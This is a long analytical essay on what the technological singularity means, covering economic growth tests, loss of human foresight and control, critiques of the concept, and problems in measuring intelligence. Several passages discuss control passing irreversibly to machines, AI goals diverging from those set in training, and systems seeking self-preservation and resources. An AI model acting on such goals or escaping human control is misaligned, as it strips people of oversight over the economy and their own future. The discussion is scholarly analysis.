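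These results are compatible. Acemoglu's estimate is reasonable if AI does a fixed and fairly short list of tasks, but it becomes too low as the list grows. Erdil and Besiroglu bring back Kremer's loop, with AI workers in place of children. To choose between the two, a forecaster has to predict what AI will be able to do, which can't be inferred in advance from population or GDP.

### The American economy in 2026

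No speed-up of this kind has yet appeared in the GDP of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, growth between 2002 and 2024 passed 3.5 percent only in 2004, when the housing bubble was starting, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in a year. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 percent.

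Much of that investment adds little to American output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. Spending on them and their equipment had reached about 2.5 percent of GDP, 1.3 points above the earlier trend. But about 1 point of that extra spending went on imported equipment, which statisticians subtract when they calculate GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Rising share prices, which encouraged people to spend more, brought the total to 0.6 percent.

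Furman's figures measure the effect of spending on AI and leave out any gain from using it. A boom in canal building could have had the same effect. He sees signs that AI has begun to raise productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large".

Productivity is the better test of Nordhaus's hypothesis, and economists disagree about the recent figures. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms were entering a "harvest phase". According to his J-curve theory, firms look less productive at first because they are spending time and money reorganising around a new technology, and the gains come later.

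*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, attributes the recent rise in productivity growth mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for business-cycle effects such as how intensively firms use their capacity. The sceptics have the better case so far, because productivity growth often jumps for a year or two without any new technology behind it. Even if Brynjolfsson is right, the economy is still very far from growing by 20 percent a year.

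### Quiggin's knife-edge

In October 2026, John Quiggin reposted *Singularity draft review* (2005), his review of Kurzweil, because he realised it already contained an analysis of AI's likely effect on growth. In the review, he considered what happens as computing keeps getting cheaper.

If people want only a little more computing as its price falls, computers keep doing much the same jobs for almost nothing, their share of the economy shrinks, and growth slows towards the low rate of the rest of the economy. If people want a great deal more, digital methods take over one industry after another, and each industry starts to improve as fast as computers do. Quiggin's example was communications, where he estimated progress at 4 or 5 percent a year for decades and then 70 percent a year from about 1990.

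The dividing line is an elasticity of demand of 1. When the price of computing halves, total spending on it rises by 41 percent if the elasticity is 1.5 and falls by 29 percent if it is 0.5. Quiggin argued that the economy can continue to grow at around 3 percent a year only if the elasticity is very close to 1, a condition he called a knife-edge.

Growth could look normal for decades even if the elasticity were slightly too high for it to last. At an elasticity of 1.1, with the price halving every two years, spending on computing would still take forty years to quadruple. Nordhaus shows that high demand alone would not make growth unlimited. If only consumers switched to information goods, growth would rise no further than the rate in the information sector. Quiggin accepted that the result might not be Kurzweil's singularity, but argued that a few years of 70 percent growth would still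 make most economic calculations irrelevant.

In November, Quiggin (2026) applied the argument to AI in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. He expected AI to take over the economy if superintelligent agents become a reality. If they don't, he thought AI might transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave most others largely unaffected, and investors would then lose most of the money they have put into data centres. This second outcome, which is the bottleneck argument seen from the customers' side, seemed a bit more plausible to him, but he wrote that nobody could tell for sure.

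### What GDP misses

One objection to using GDP is that it responds late. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) described how slowly electricity changed manufacturing. Factories were built around a large central engine that drove every machine by belts, and owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned the building. The first public power stations opened in the 1880s, but the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s. A similar delay would make GDP a poor early warning of a singularity. The objection is weaker against GDP as a definition, because the factories of 1900 had not yet changed much.

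GDP also undercounts goods that are free or improve quickly. When someone gets a useful answer from a free chatbot, GDP does not include the benefit to that person. Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) gives estimates by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, who treat the American AI sector as an economy of its own. They put its output at about $250 billion in 2025, under 1 percent of US GDP, but estimate that it was growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjusting for quality. The newsletter Import AI quotes their view that this growth is "largely invisible" in conventional statistics. Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to start separate accounts for AI.

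The adjusted figure combines growth in data centres with improvements in chips and algorithms. It is closer to a measure of how much work machines do than of how much people gain, since the thousandth answer from a chatbot may be worth much less to someone than the first. GDP, by contrast, understates the gain because it leaves out any value an answer has beyond its price. But the error would have to be huge to hide an economic singularity. If true growth were 20 percent a year and statisticians recorded 3 percent, the economy would be more than four times its official size after ten years.

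A harder problem is that output could grow without making people better off. If machines mostly built more machines, the new machines would count as investment in GDP, which could grow by 20 percent a year while people consumed no more than before. Wages rise in Nordhaus's model, but he warns that who benefits would depend on politics, taxes and who owns the capital.

Intelligence could also grow much faster than output. In the bottleneck example, a superintelligence that did all the work except the tenth left to humans would raise output at most tenfold. Followers of Good would say the singularity had happened. But a tenfold rise spread over thirty years is growth of 8 percent a year, far below Nordhaus's threshold and slower than China's economy grew for much of its long boom.

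## The view that the singularity is where humans lose foresight or control

An economy could grow slowly and still become impossible for people to predict or direct. Vinge thought nobody could see past the arrival of superhuman minds, and wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he compared people today trying to imagine what comes afterwards to a flatworm trying to imagine opera. He added that this makes long-term thinking impractical, unless the singularity fails to happen.

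### Why a smarter mind should be unpredictable

Vinge first encountered the problem as a writer. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee with human intelligence, and he thought the important sequel would be about the first human to get a similar boost. By his account, quoted in *Vinge law*, he tried something like it and the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that authors should keep such characters offstage, or show them as children, in disguise, or senile. *Vinge law* adds that authors can fake speed more easily than depth, because a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months.

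Yudkowsky gives the general argument in terms of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Suppose someone could always predict where Deep Blue would move.
2. That person could then play as well as Deep Blue, by making the predicted moves.
3. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot always predict its moves.

The strong form of the argument concludes that the future is absolutely unpredictable after smarter-than-human intelligence is created. The three steps are sound, but they are about individual moves, and the conclusion extends to everything that follows from those moves.

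### What a weaker player can predict

Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence* describes a game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. A weak player trying to guess the next move can only look for the best move they can find, so they would make the same guess for either man. Their belief that Kasparov is better changes only who they expect to win. Similarly, a visitor to an unfamiliar city cannot predict which turns a friend will take on the drive to the airport, but can be confident of arriving because they know where the friend wants to go and that the friend can drive.

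*Vingean uncertainty* makes the point more precisely by comparing Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a program that moves at random. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an onlooker gives every legal move a probability, and RandomBlue chooses its moves using those same probabilities. The onlooker therefore has the same expectations about each program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it has probably found something the onlooker missed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, the onlooker can hold both beliefs only because they cannot calculate every line of play to its end. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so a smarter player cannot find anything better and even its moves are predictable.

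This refutes "absolutely unpredictable", but it leaves room for a large loss of foresight. In chess, the players' goal is fixed by the rules and known to everyone. The forecast that Kasparov will win also covers a vast number of final positions, so it is very little help in predicting which pawns will be left on the board. Many questions about a world with superintelligence are like the one about the pawns. People want to know whether they will have jobs, countries or even lives, and all of these could be incidental to the machines' goals.

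### The objections of 1998

In the 1998 debate, Bostrom, who had separated unpredictability from Vinge's other claims, stressed how strong a claim it was. It means that people cannot know anything about the world after the singularity, which is a much stronger claim than that they happen not to know. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could anticipate the effects of their actions.

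Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent ones competed, he thought it should be possible to predict some of their behaviour using economics. He based his other predictions on a superintelligence's values. He argued that people can influence the values of the first superintelligence because they will build it, and that it will have the technology to reshape the world to fit those values. Under what he called the track hypothesis, each plausible set of values puts history on a track towards its own end state, and a forecaster who knows the values can predict that end state at least in outline. He accepted that if the goal were to maximise pleasure, for example, it might be hard to work out what the resulting universe would look like, or to imagine living in it.

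The track hypothesis works only if the builders give the machine the values they intend. In 1998 Bostrom thought they would unless they made a serious mistake. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite his 2014 book for the gloomier view that a system's final goals may differ from those its developers specified in training. They also take from Bostrom the idea that a system with almost any open-ended goal will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. That idea supports Bostrom's prediction of expansion into space, but it does not help predict the expansion's purpose.

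Vinge had used a comparison with goldfish to illustrate how little humans would understand of their successors. Hanson objected that this assumes a single scale of intelligence on which no creature can understand another much higher up. He thought the important divide was between minds that can handle abstract ideas in general and minds that cannot. People, unlike goldfish, can already handle such ideas, so they should be able to grasp the general nature of a far more capable mind, at least if someone explained it to them. Groups also understand things that none of their members understands alone. Hanson thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stopping at a wall.

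Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians' list, argued that even insects do better than such comparisons suggest. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and lice and fleas have long lived off them. Their simple model of the world covers a few aspects of human behaviour, and they cope with those. This is limited comfort, because a butterfly's model does not prepare it for other human actions, such as spraying insecticide.

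Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and that he found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. In that picture, the conscious part of a superhuman mind is no greater than a human's, but it has extraordinarily good intuition because of an enormous amount of unconscious processing. People might then understand such a mind's decisions without being able to follow how it reached them.

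Hanson replied that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and that the real issue was timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that a billion years of further progress could produce a world that is very hard to picture now. Vinge expected that much change within a few years of the first superhuman machines. This version of the claim is better because we always foresee less the further ahead we look, and the question becomes how much shorter the range of our foresight will get. However, Vinge did not stick to this version, and he made his flatworm comparison nine years later.

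The physicist Michael Nielsen began by defining something as predictable if people have grounds for thinking some of its possible outcomes more likely than others. The 1996 US presidential election was predictable in this sense because the evidence strongly favoured Bill Clinton over Bob Dole, though nobody could be certain who would win.

Physics and computer science provide grounds for predicting some limits on technology, whatever minds exist. Very likely no machine will ever send a signal faster than light, because such signals would let people send messages into the past. In 1982 physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proof used only facts known since the 1920s, which suggests that people may find many more limits without discovering new physics. Nielsen's example from computer science was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out the output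 of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. It is solvable in principle, but even fairly small cases can require more time and memory than any machine will have. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal humans could state and objectively measure might be attainable, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear exceptions.

These limits are the safest predictions in the debate, but they rule out very little that people worry about. Nielsen himself was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop. He pointed out that this is very hard to forecast even without superintelligence.

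### A horizon that moves with the observer

The AI researcher Alexander Chislenko thought that talk of unpredictability left out the observer, who predicts particular quantities a certain time ahead. He wrote that the singularity had already arrived for most people, who have never tried to understand how technology and society are changing together. Research organisations with good models might keep their foresight much longer. He therefore preferred to speak of a "Concept Horizon", which different people cross at different times and which keeps moving away. More and Kurzweil, in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, also note that a prediction horizon does not need a fixed date, though people sometimes put it around 2035.

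Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see the change as a horizon. He kept "singularity" because "horizon" reminded him of earlier upheavals, which the human mind had been flexible enough to absorb. He expected a change more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. The word "horizon" also implies that someone who crosses it remains the same person. Vinge did not think anyone would say that an embryo passes a horizon when it becomes a child, even though the child includes everything the embryo was.

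The two images lead to different predictions. If the limit on foresight is like a horizon, it recedes as people approach it, and forecasters in 2026 should be able to foresee 2040 about as well as forecasters in 1993 could foresee 2007. If it is like a wall, it stays where it is, and forecasts made in 1993, 2010 and 2026 should all break down at around the same date.

Chislenko was right that any such test must specify whose foresight it is about and what they are trying to foresee. But if everyone has their own singularity, the idea no longer marks a turning point in history. A date for humanity as a whole would have to depend on the best-informed people with unenhanced minds, since they would be the last to lose foresight.

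### Losing control and no longer being needed

Vinge's 1993 paper also described the singularity as a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good imagined would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Losing control is different from losing foresight. An airline passenger has no control over the plane but can predict where it will land, and a government can close a chemical plant that none of its ministers understands.

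In a related view, the economists Growiec and Prettner define the technological singularity as a state in which the global economy and civilisation no longer need human input. The threshold is reached when AI can do every economically valuable task better than people can. After that, people would have jobs only while they cost less than machines, and growth would depend mainly on how fast the economy could add computers and robots. They think output could eventually grow almost as fast as computing power, which they estimate grows 20 to 30 percent a year.

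People could be unnecessary and still be in charge, like the shareholders of a fully automated company. Growiec and Prettner doubt that this would last, because human decisions would be by far the slowest step in an automated economy, and firms that insisted on them would lose to firms that did not. Control could pass to machines even if the machines were not hostile, and they expect the change to be irreversible because machine abilities would keep growing faster than human ones. Their argument resembles Vinge's claim that bans on automation only give the advantage to someone else, and it has the same weakness. A rule that slows every firm equally puts none of them at a disadvantage, so the outcome depends on whether governments can enforce such a rule everywhere.

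Conversely, machines could make all the important decisions while still needing people to repair power stations. Nielsen described another way some criteria could be met without others, in which superintelligent machines have little interest in what people care about. Humans and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly compete for different things. If machines and people also competed mostly for different things, machines might do all the leading research while human politics went on much as before.

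### How to measure foresight

Forecasters could measure foresight by asking experts the same kinds of questions every year and scoring their answers after one, five and ten years. The Brier score, a standard method, is the average squared gap between the probability an expert gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. If the ten-year scores worsened to 0.25, followed by the five-year scores and then the one-year scores, the prediction horizon would be getting shorter.

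Checking that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time would not be enough. *Vingean uncertainty* points out that if Deep Blue has twenty legal moves, someone who knows nothing about chess is sure to pass that kind of test by giving each move a 5 percent chance. Experts have to do better than someone who spreads the probabilities evenly, a requirement close to Nielsen's definition of predictability.

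The choice of questions could easily decide the result. Chislenko warned that published forecasts of population, weather or oil prices might be fairly accurate and yet no longer reflect how civilisation was developing. A war or a pandemic could ruin the scores even if machines played no part, and ten-year forecasts could not be scored until a decade after they were made. Bad scores would also show only that experts had failed to foresee events, not that foresight was impossible, as Vinge's wall requires. Perhaps the worst problem is that experts can consult AI, so their scores might improve even as they understood less and less of the reasoning behind their own forecasts.

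### How to measure control and indispensability

One way to measure control is to estimate the share of machine decisions that people can check. Inspectors could take a random sample of decisions from a bank or a hospital, plant some known errors, and count how many a qualified person finds in an hour. But a percentage gives a routine payment the same weight as a decision to launch a missile. The result also depends on how many people work together, since a team can check things that no individual can. And someone who finds an error may have no power to reverse the decision.

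In 1998, Vinge suggested two symptoms of humans ceasing to be indispensable. The most effective research organisations would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers, and technology would cause lasting unemployment rather than moving jobs to new sectors. Both are fairly easy to observe, but cuts to research budgets could also end a shortage of scientists, and a long slump could look like technological unemployment.

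A more direct measure is how much the economy would produce if everyone stopped working. Nobody can run that experiment on the whole world, and the share of costs that goes to human work is a poor substitute. In the earlier bottleneck example, human work began at 10 percent of costs and the elasticity of substitution was 0.5. Without any human work, output in that economy would be zero. With an elasticity of 2, the equation becomes

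Y = (0.9√M + 0.1√H)²

Human work again starts at 10 percent of costs, but if it disappears (H = 0) while machine work stays at 1, output falls only to 81 percent of its previous level. The two economies would have identical accounts until people stopped working.

The measure also doesn't account for whether the output is useful to people. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning that companies operating without humans might form a "production web" that no longer serves human values. Such an economy could meet their definition of the singularity while producing enormous amounts of goods that nobody wanted.

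If some jobs are essential, an economy without people would produce little or nothing until machines could do the last of those jobs, and then its output would jump. The point at which people stop being indispensable could therefore be much sharper than the loss of foresight, which is gradual. But measuring output without people would give almost no warning that this point was near.

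## The view that the concept is too ill-defined to use

Our ability to foresee the future could fade over decades, while people could stay indispensable until machines learned the last essential job. Even forecasters who define the singularity by human limits may therefore be predicting the dates of different events. Some critics see disagreements like this as a reason to give up the word, and Tim Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, urges futurists to do so as soon as possible. Others object to the concept's mathematics, evidence or religious tone, and an answer to one objection may not answer another. A good test of each objection is whether it still applies to a definition with a specified quantity and threshold, such as Nordhaus's, in which output grows by more than 20 percent a year.

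### Meanings that conflict

In 2007, Yudkowsky sorted the followers of Kurzweil, Vinge and Good into three schools and gave each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
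| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be stranger than most science fiction | The future after that is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Minds smarter than ours can build still smarter ones | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence soon follows |

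The core claims support one another, since accelerating technology would bring smarter minds sooner, and those minds could then speed technology up and make the future stranger. The strong claims, however, conflict, as Yudkowsky shows with the example of someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. On the strong event-horizon view, such predictions are impossible, because they require outguessing minds better than one's own. On the strong intelligence-explosion view, the forecast is far too low, because designers who think at the speed of transistors would not keep to a doubling time that human engineers set. These two views also contradict each other. Anyone who claims that intelligence will climb far above the human level before it meets physical limits is making a prediction that the strong event-horizon view rules out.

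Three schools were not enough for Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, who found nine meanings in the literature.

| Meaning | What happens | Proponents Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of new technology | Gary Flake |
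| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates a smarter-than-human mind | The Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | People can no longer predict the future from what they know now | Vernor Vinge |
| Phase transition | New forms of organisation take over, for example when artificial minds succeed humanity | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
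| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger gains but less stability, and ends in a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down | The Extropians' list of frequently asked questions, Theodore Modis |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date | Few, if any |

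The Extropians defined the singularity as an inflexion point, the time when technology develops fastest. This is nearly the opposite of accelerating change. Two forecasters could both predict a singularity in 2040, one meaning that growth would take off that year and the other that it would start to slow. Yudkowsky also objected that nothing seemed to follow from the inflexion point. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from the definition, and wanted an argument with premises and a conclusion.

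The computer scientist Amnon Eden thinks the differences matter less than they seem. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), he says that all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century combine superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. This is true only if many accounts don't count as careful. Machine intelligence that rises at a constant rate past the human level involves no acceleration, and Hanson's economy of copied human minds contains no superintelligence. Eden also concedes that the word covers two very different prospects, AI that may threaten human existence and enhanced people who overcome disease and ageing, and he blames this ambiguity for endless confusion.

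Some of the confusion comes from using evidence for one meaning of "singularity" to support another. Sandberg points out that charts of past growth probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, since neither has to develop from an existing trend. The falling price of computation is evidence for accelerating change, which is a different claim from saying that nobody can foresee 2050. The complaint about conflicting meanings is therefore a fair criticism of the word and of writers who make this mistake, but it does not apply to Nordhaus's version, which has one meaning.

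### A name that promises infinity

In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten objects to the name on mathematical grounds. A literal singularity would require machine intelligence to grow faster than any exponential. Felten says exponential growth is very common in nature and society, but "virtually nothing" grows faster than that. He knows of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity in AI.

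He is right about exponentials but wrong about the history of growth. In a comment below the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that population once grew by 0.001 percent a year, then by 0.01, then 0.1 and then 1 percent, and that most measures of human output show the same pattern over the long run. Growth has been roughly exponential only since about 1950. Christiano didn't expect growth rates to rise forever either. He thought the useful question was whether the economy had room to grow by 10 or 100 percent a year, and that most people would call a large enough rise a singularity. Nordhaus tested a very similar question.

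Tyler objects that the name "singularity" suggests something becomes infinite and that it happens only once. He also thinks futurists cannot decide whether they mean a black hole's horizon or its centre. He would return to Good's "intelligence explosion", since real explosions begin with exponential growth. That term would suit Good's followers, but an economist who expects output to grow by 20 percent a year has not predicted an intelligence explosion and would need another term.

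Calling the concept "singularity" may be a bad choice, but that is not evidence against the concept itself. Physicists kept using the word "atom", which comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", after they had split one. Still, Sandberg notes that the name "singularity" has led people to assume that the forecast involves a mathematical infinity and to dismiss it as unphysical.

### Picking whichever quantity is rising

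In the 1998 debate, Alexander Chislenko suggested that forecasters notice a quantity when its growth is most exciting, which is often shortly before it slows. They first watched population, which for a time followed a hyperbola. When its growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, which slowed too. They next watched expansion into space, and before that slowed they turned to computer memory and speed. Each time, he wrote, all of history looked like a preparation for the explosion of that one quantity. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

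The record supports him fairly well. Henry Adams chose coal, whose growth later slowed, and von Foerster's team published their population formula in 1960, eight years before the growth rate peaked. The predicted date also depends largely on the quantity chosen. Among the studies in Sandberg's survey, a curve fitted to discoveries in physics has its turning point in 1925, and a model of world population has one in 2000. A series of Western economic crises converges on about 2080, and Gerald Hawkins's series of "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thinking, converges on 2053. Hawkins had five data points, and his formula, in which each gap is a quarter of the one before, predicted a mindstep around the end of 2021. Sandberg adds that people who already believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to try equations that produce it.

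Vinge granted Chislenko's point and compared it with engineering, where designers use big gains in one area, such as computer chips, to make up for poor progress in another, such as batteries. But he thought computing was a special case, because if powerful computers make superhuman intelligence possible, there is an objective reason to watch them, however exciting or dull their growth is.

This is the right kind of answer, because it rests on a theory of what the quantity does rather than on how steeply its curve rises. It is only as good as that theory, though, and Vinge called the link between hardware and intelligence no more than plausible. Chislenko's charge of picking the most exciting curve applies less to Nordhaus's choice of economic output, since the world economy grows by only about 3 percent a year. But naming a quantity does not show that it is the one that matters, and a follower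 of Good could accept all of Nordhaus's figures and still think he should have measured intelligence instead.

### Claims that cannot fail

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present his argument in New York and wrote a scathing account of it for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. He also objected to the phrase "absent defeaters", which Chalmers attached to every premise. When someone asked what a defeater was, the answer seemed to be anything people or nature could do to hinder the development of AI. In that case, Pigliucci wrote, the argument amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)".

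The published paper answers most of this criticism. Chalmers defines all three levels there, and he limits defeaters to things that stop systems from using an ability they have. He says explicitly that counting anything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater would make the conclusion nearly trivial. Under his definition, the argument fails if systems never have the ability to build much smarter successors.

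A footnote reopens the gap a little. Chalmers admits that the line between lacking an ability and being unable to use it is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side. Suppose self-improvement stalls because nobody can build chip factories fast enough. A critic would say that AI systems could not produce superintelligence after all, and a defender could call the shortage a defeater and keep the argument. Chalmers says the blurriness will not matter much for his purposes, but bottlenecks are among the main reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion, so it matters a good deal for testing his claim. His time limit is generous too. He allows centuries for human-level AI, so nobody who read the paper in 2010 could live to see that premise fail. (He also gave a personal estimate that people can check sooner. He thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100,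 but would have been surprised to see it within three decades.)

Tyler makes a related complaint about Kurzweil's prediction of change so rapid that it will irreversibly transform human life. He answers that this has already happened and will probably happen again. Without a threshold, nobody can tell which transformation counts as the singularity, and Tyler expects that no one will ever date it in retrospect.

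The charge that the concept is too ill-defined to use is wrong about forecasts with dates, several of which have failed. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021. He later marked the essay obsolete and gave up its argument from hardware trends. The charge is also wrong about claims that name a measure. In 1998 Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors behind it, and checked this against the growth of the world economy. Growth had sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, even though the processors behind it were human brains, which ran no faster. Vinge might have rejected that reading, but once Hanson had fixed a measure, he needed only a few lines to challenge the claim.

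A quantity and a threshold are not quite enough to make Nordhaus's version testable. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60 percent in 2022 as new oil fields came into production, which is not what people mean by a singularity. A testable version would also need to specify whose output must grow by 20 percent a year, for how long and by what date. For example, the criterion could be that world output grows at that rate for ten consecutive years, beginning before 2100.

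### Religion and rhetoric

A blogger for Scientific American called the movement around Kurzweil a "cult" and repeated the nickname "rapture of the geeks". The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) argues in *Singular Simplicity* that the story persuades because it is so bold. He says readers are so busy taking in things they had thought impossible, such as robots that swim in the bloodstream and repair it, that they forget to doubt them. Yudkowsky was tired of the religious comparison by 2007. He listed "geek religion" as a fourth meaning of "singularity", which he said people invent after reading a blog post about a newspaper article on the subject.

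Fisher and Severini make the charge more precise by distinguishing people who think AI will inevitably transform society from people who think it probably will. To justify inevitability, someone would have to be certain that machines can be intelligent, that history will go on working as it has, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They conclude that arguments for inevitability rely more on "a sort of faith in technology" than on science. They consider the probable version difficult but not impossible to defend.

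They go too far in saying that the underlying questions have no scientific answer. One of these questions is whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate, and they cite economists who found that research productivity was halving about every thirteen years. Another of their examples is a forecast by Modis, a sceptic, who fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 percent. That forecast could also be tested, and it was wrong, as internet use in the United States has reached about 92 percent.

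Believers have noticed the danger themselves. In his 1998 reply to Yudkowsky, Vinge felt strongly drawn to the view that the singularity was both good and inevitable, but remarked that this pairing had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not they were true. He added that it is sometimes true. Fisher and Severini worry that belief in inevitability could be self-fulfilling, since companies and states that are sure someone will build such machines will race to be first. That is a good reason to challenge the belief in public, but it doesn't show that the forecast is false.

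An idea's resemblance to a religion is weak evidence about whether it is correct. The comparison is a fair criticism of people who claim certainty, or who say that nothing beyond the singularity can be known and so there is no point in asking. Sandberg, whom Hanson quoted in the 1998 debate, compared the latter position to ending an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". The criticism does not apply to Nordhaus, who set up tests for his singularity and concluded that it was not near.

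### Precise theses and unclear edges

Defenders of the concept reply that a vague word can refer to precise theses. Similarly, Yudkowsky wrote in a 1998 message, quoted by Hanson, that Vinge's view was correct but too abstract to debate until someone turned it into a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge. Chalmers later did this by setting aside a loose sense of the word (rapid change with unpredictable results) and a very strict one (speed and intelligence become infinite). He kept a moderate sense, an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described.

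The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, also stated a thesis in order to reject it. He defined the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially, soon exceeding human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but no runaway growth. His main reason was that doing a task well is different from improving one's ability to do it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, for example, but human researchers had made every improvement to deep learning itself. That was a fair description in 2016 but is no longer true. His conclusion may still be right, but evidence could test his argument, which would be impossible if the concept were empty.

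Precise definitions of the singularity can conflict. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) separates a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. Exponential growth is enough to meet Walsh's definition but can never meet the strong one. The paper recommends the strong definition on the grounds that any world that met it would meet all the others, but this is wrong. In the earlier example of an economy with bottlenecks, unlimited machine work raises output only tenfold, so infinite intelligence need not bring an economic singularity. Although the strong definition is exact, it describes an event that hardly anyone expects, since it requires a real quantity to become infinite.

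Critics can weaken the case for a singularity when the thesis is definite enough to argue against. *Against the singularity hypothesis* attacks the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme versions are highly improbable, but defends the idea that self-improvement could, within a short time, change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. The debate has moved to this vaguer claim, and its defenders still need to specify how short the time and how large the change would be.

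Many useful concepts have unclear edges. Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, but they agree that Britain had industrialised by 1900. The same reasoning is a good defence of each singularity thesis taken separately. Nordhaus could have set his growth threshold at 15 or 25 percent without changing much, and Chalmers's gap between a mouse and the cleverest human is enormous even without a precise way to measure it.

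"Singularity" still does not work as a name for one event, because the rival views disagree even about cases that are not borderline. Hanson's economy of copied minds would be far past Nordhaus's threshold, yet Yudkowsky does not count it as an intelligence explosion.

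## Whether intelligence can be measured well enough to define a singularity

Yudkowsky excludes Hanson's economy of copied minds because nobody in it is smarter than the smartest people alive today. Applying that rule to machines requires deciding which of two minds is more intelligent, which is difficult but often possible. Defining the singularity by the growth of intelligence also requires measuring how much more intelligent one mind is than another. This is harder, because the same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another.

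### Ranking minds

Müller (2020) writes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume that intelligence has a single dimension, so that all minds can be ranked on one scale. Müller adds that neither discusses intelligence at any length in his books. The leading AI models of 2026 show why the assumption of a single dimension is doubtful. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics tests, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164. Which model is more intelligent depends on the weight given to each subject, and nobody has a neutral way to choose the weights.

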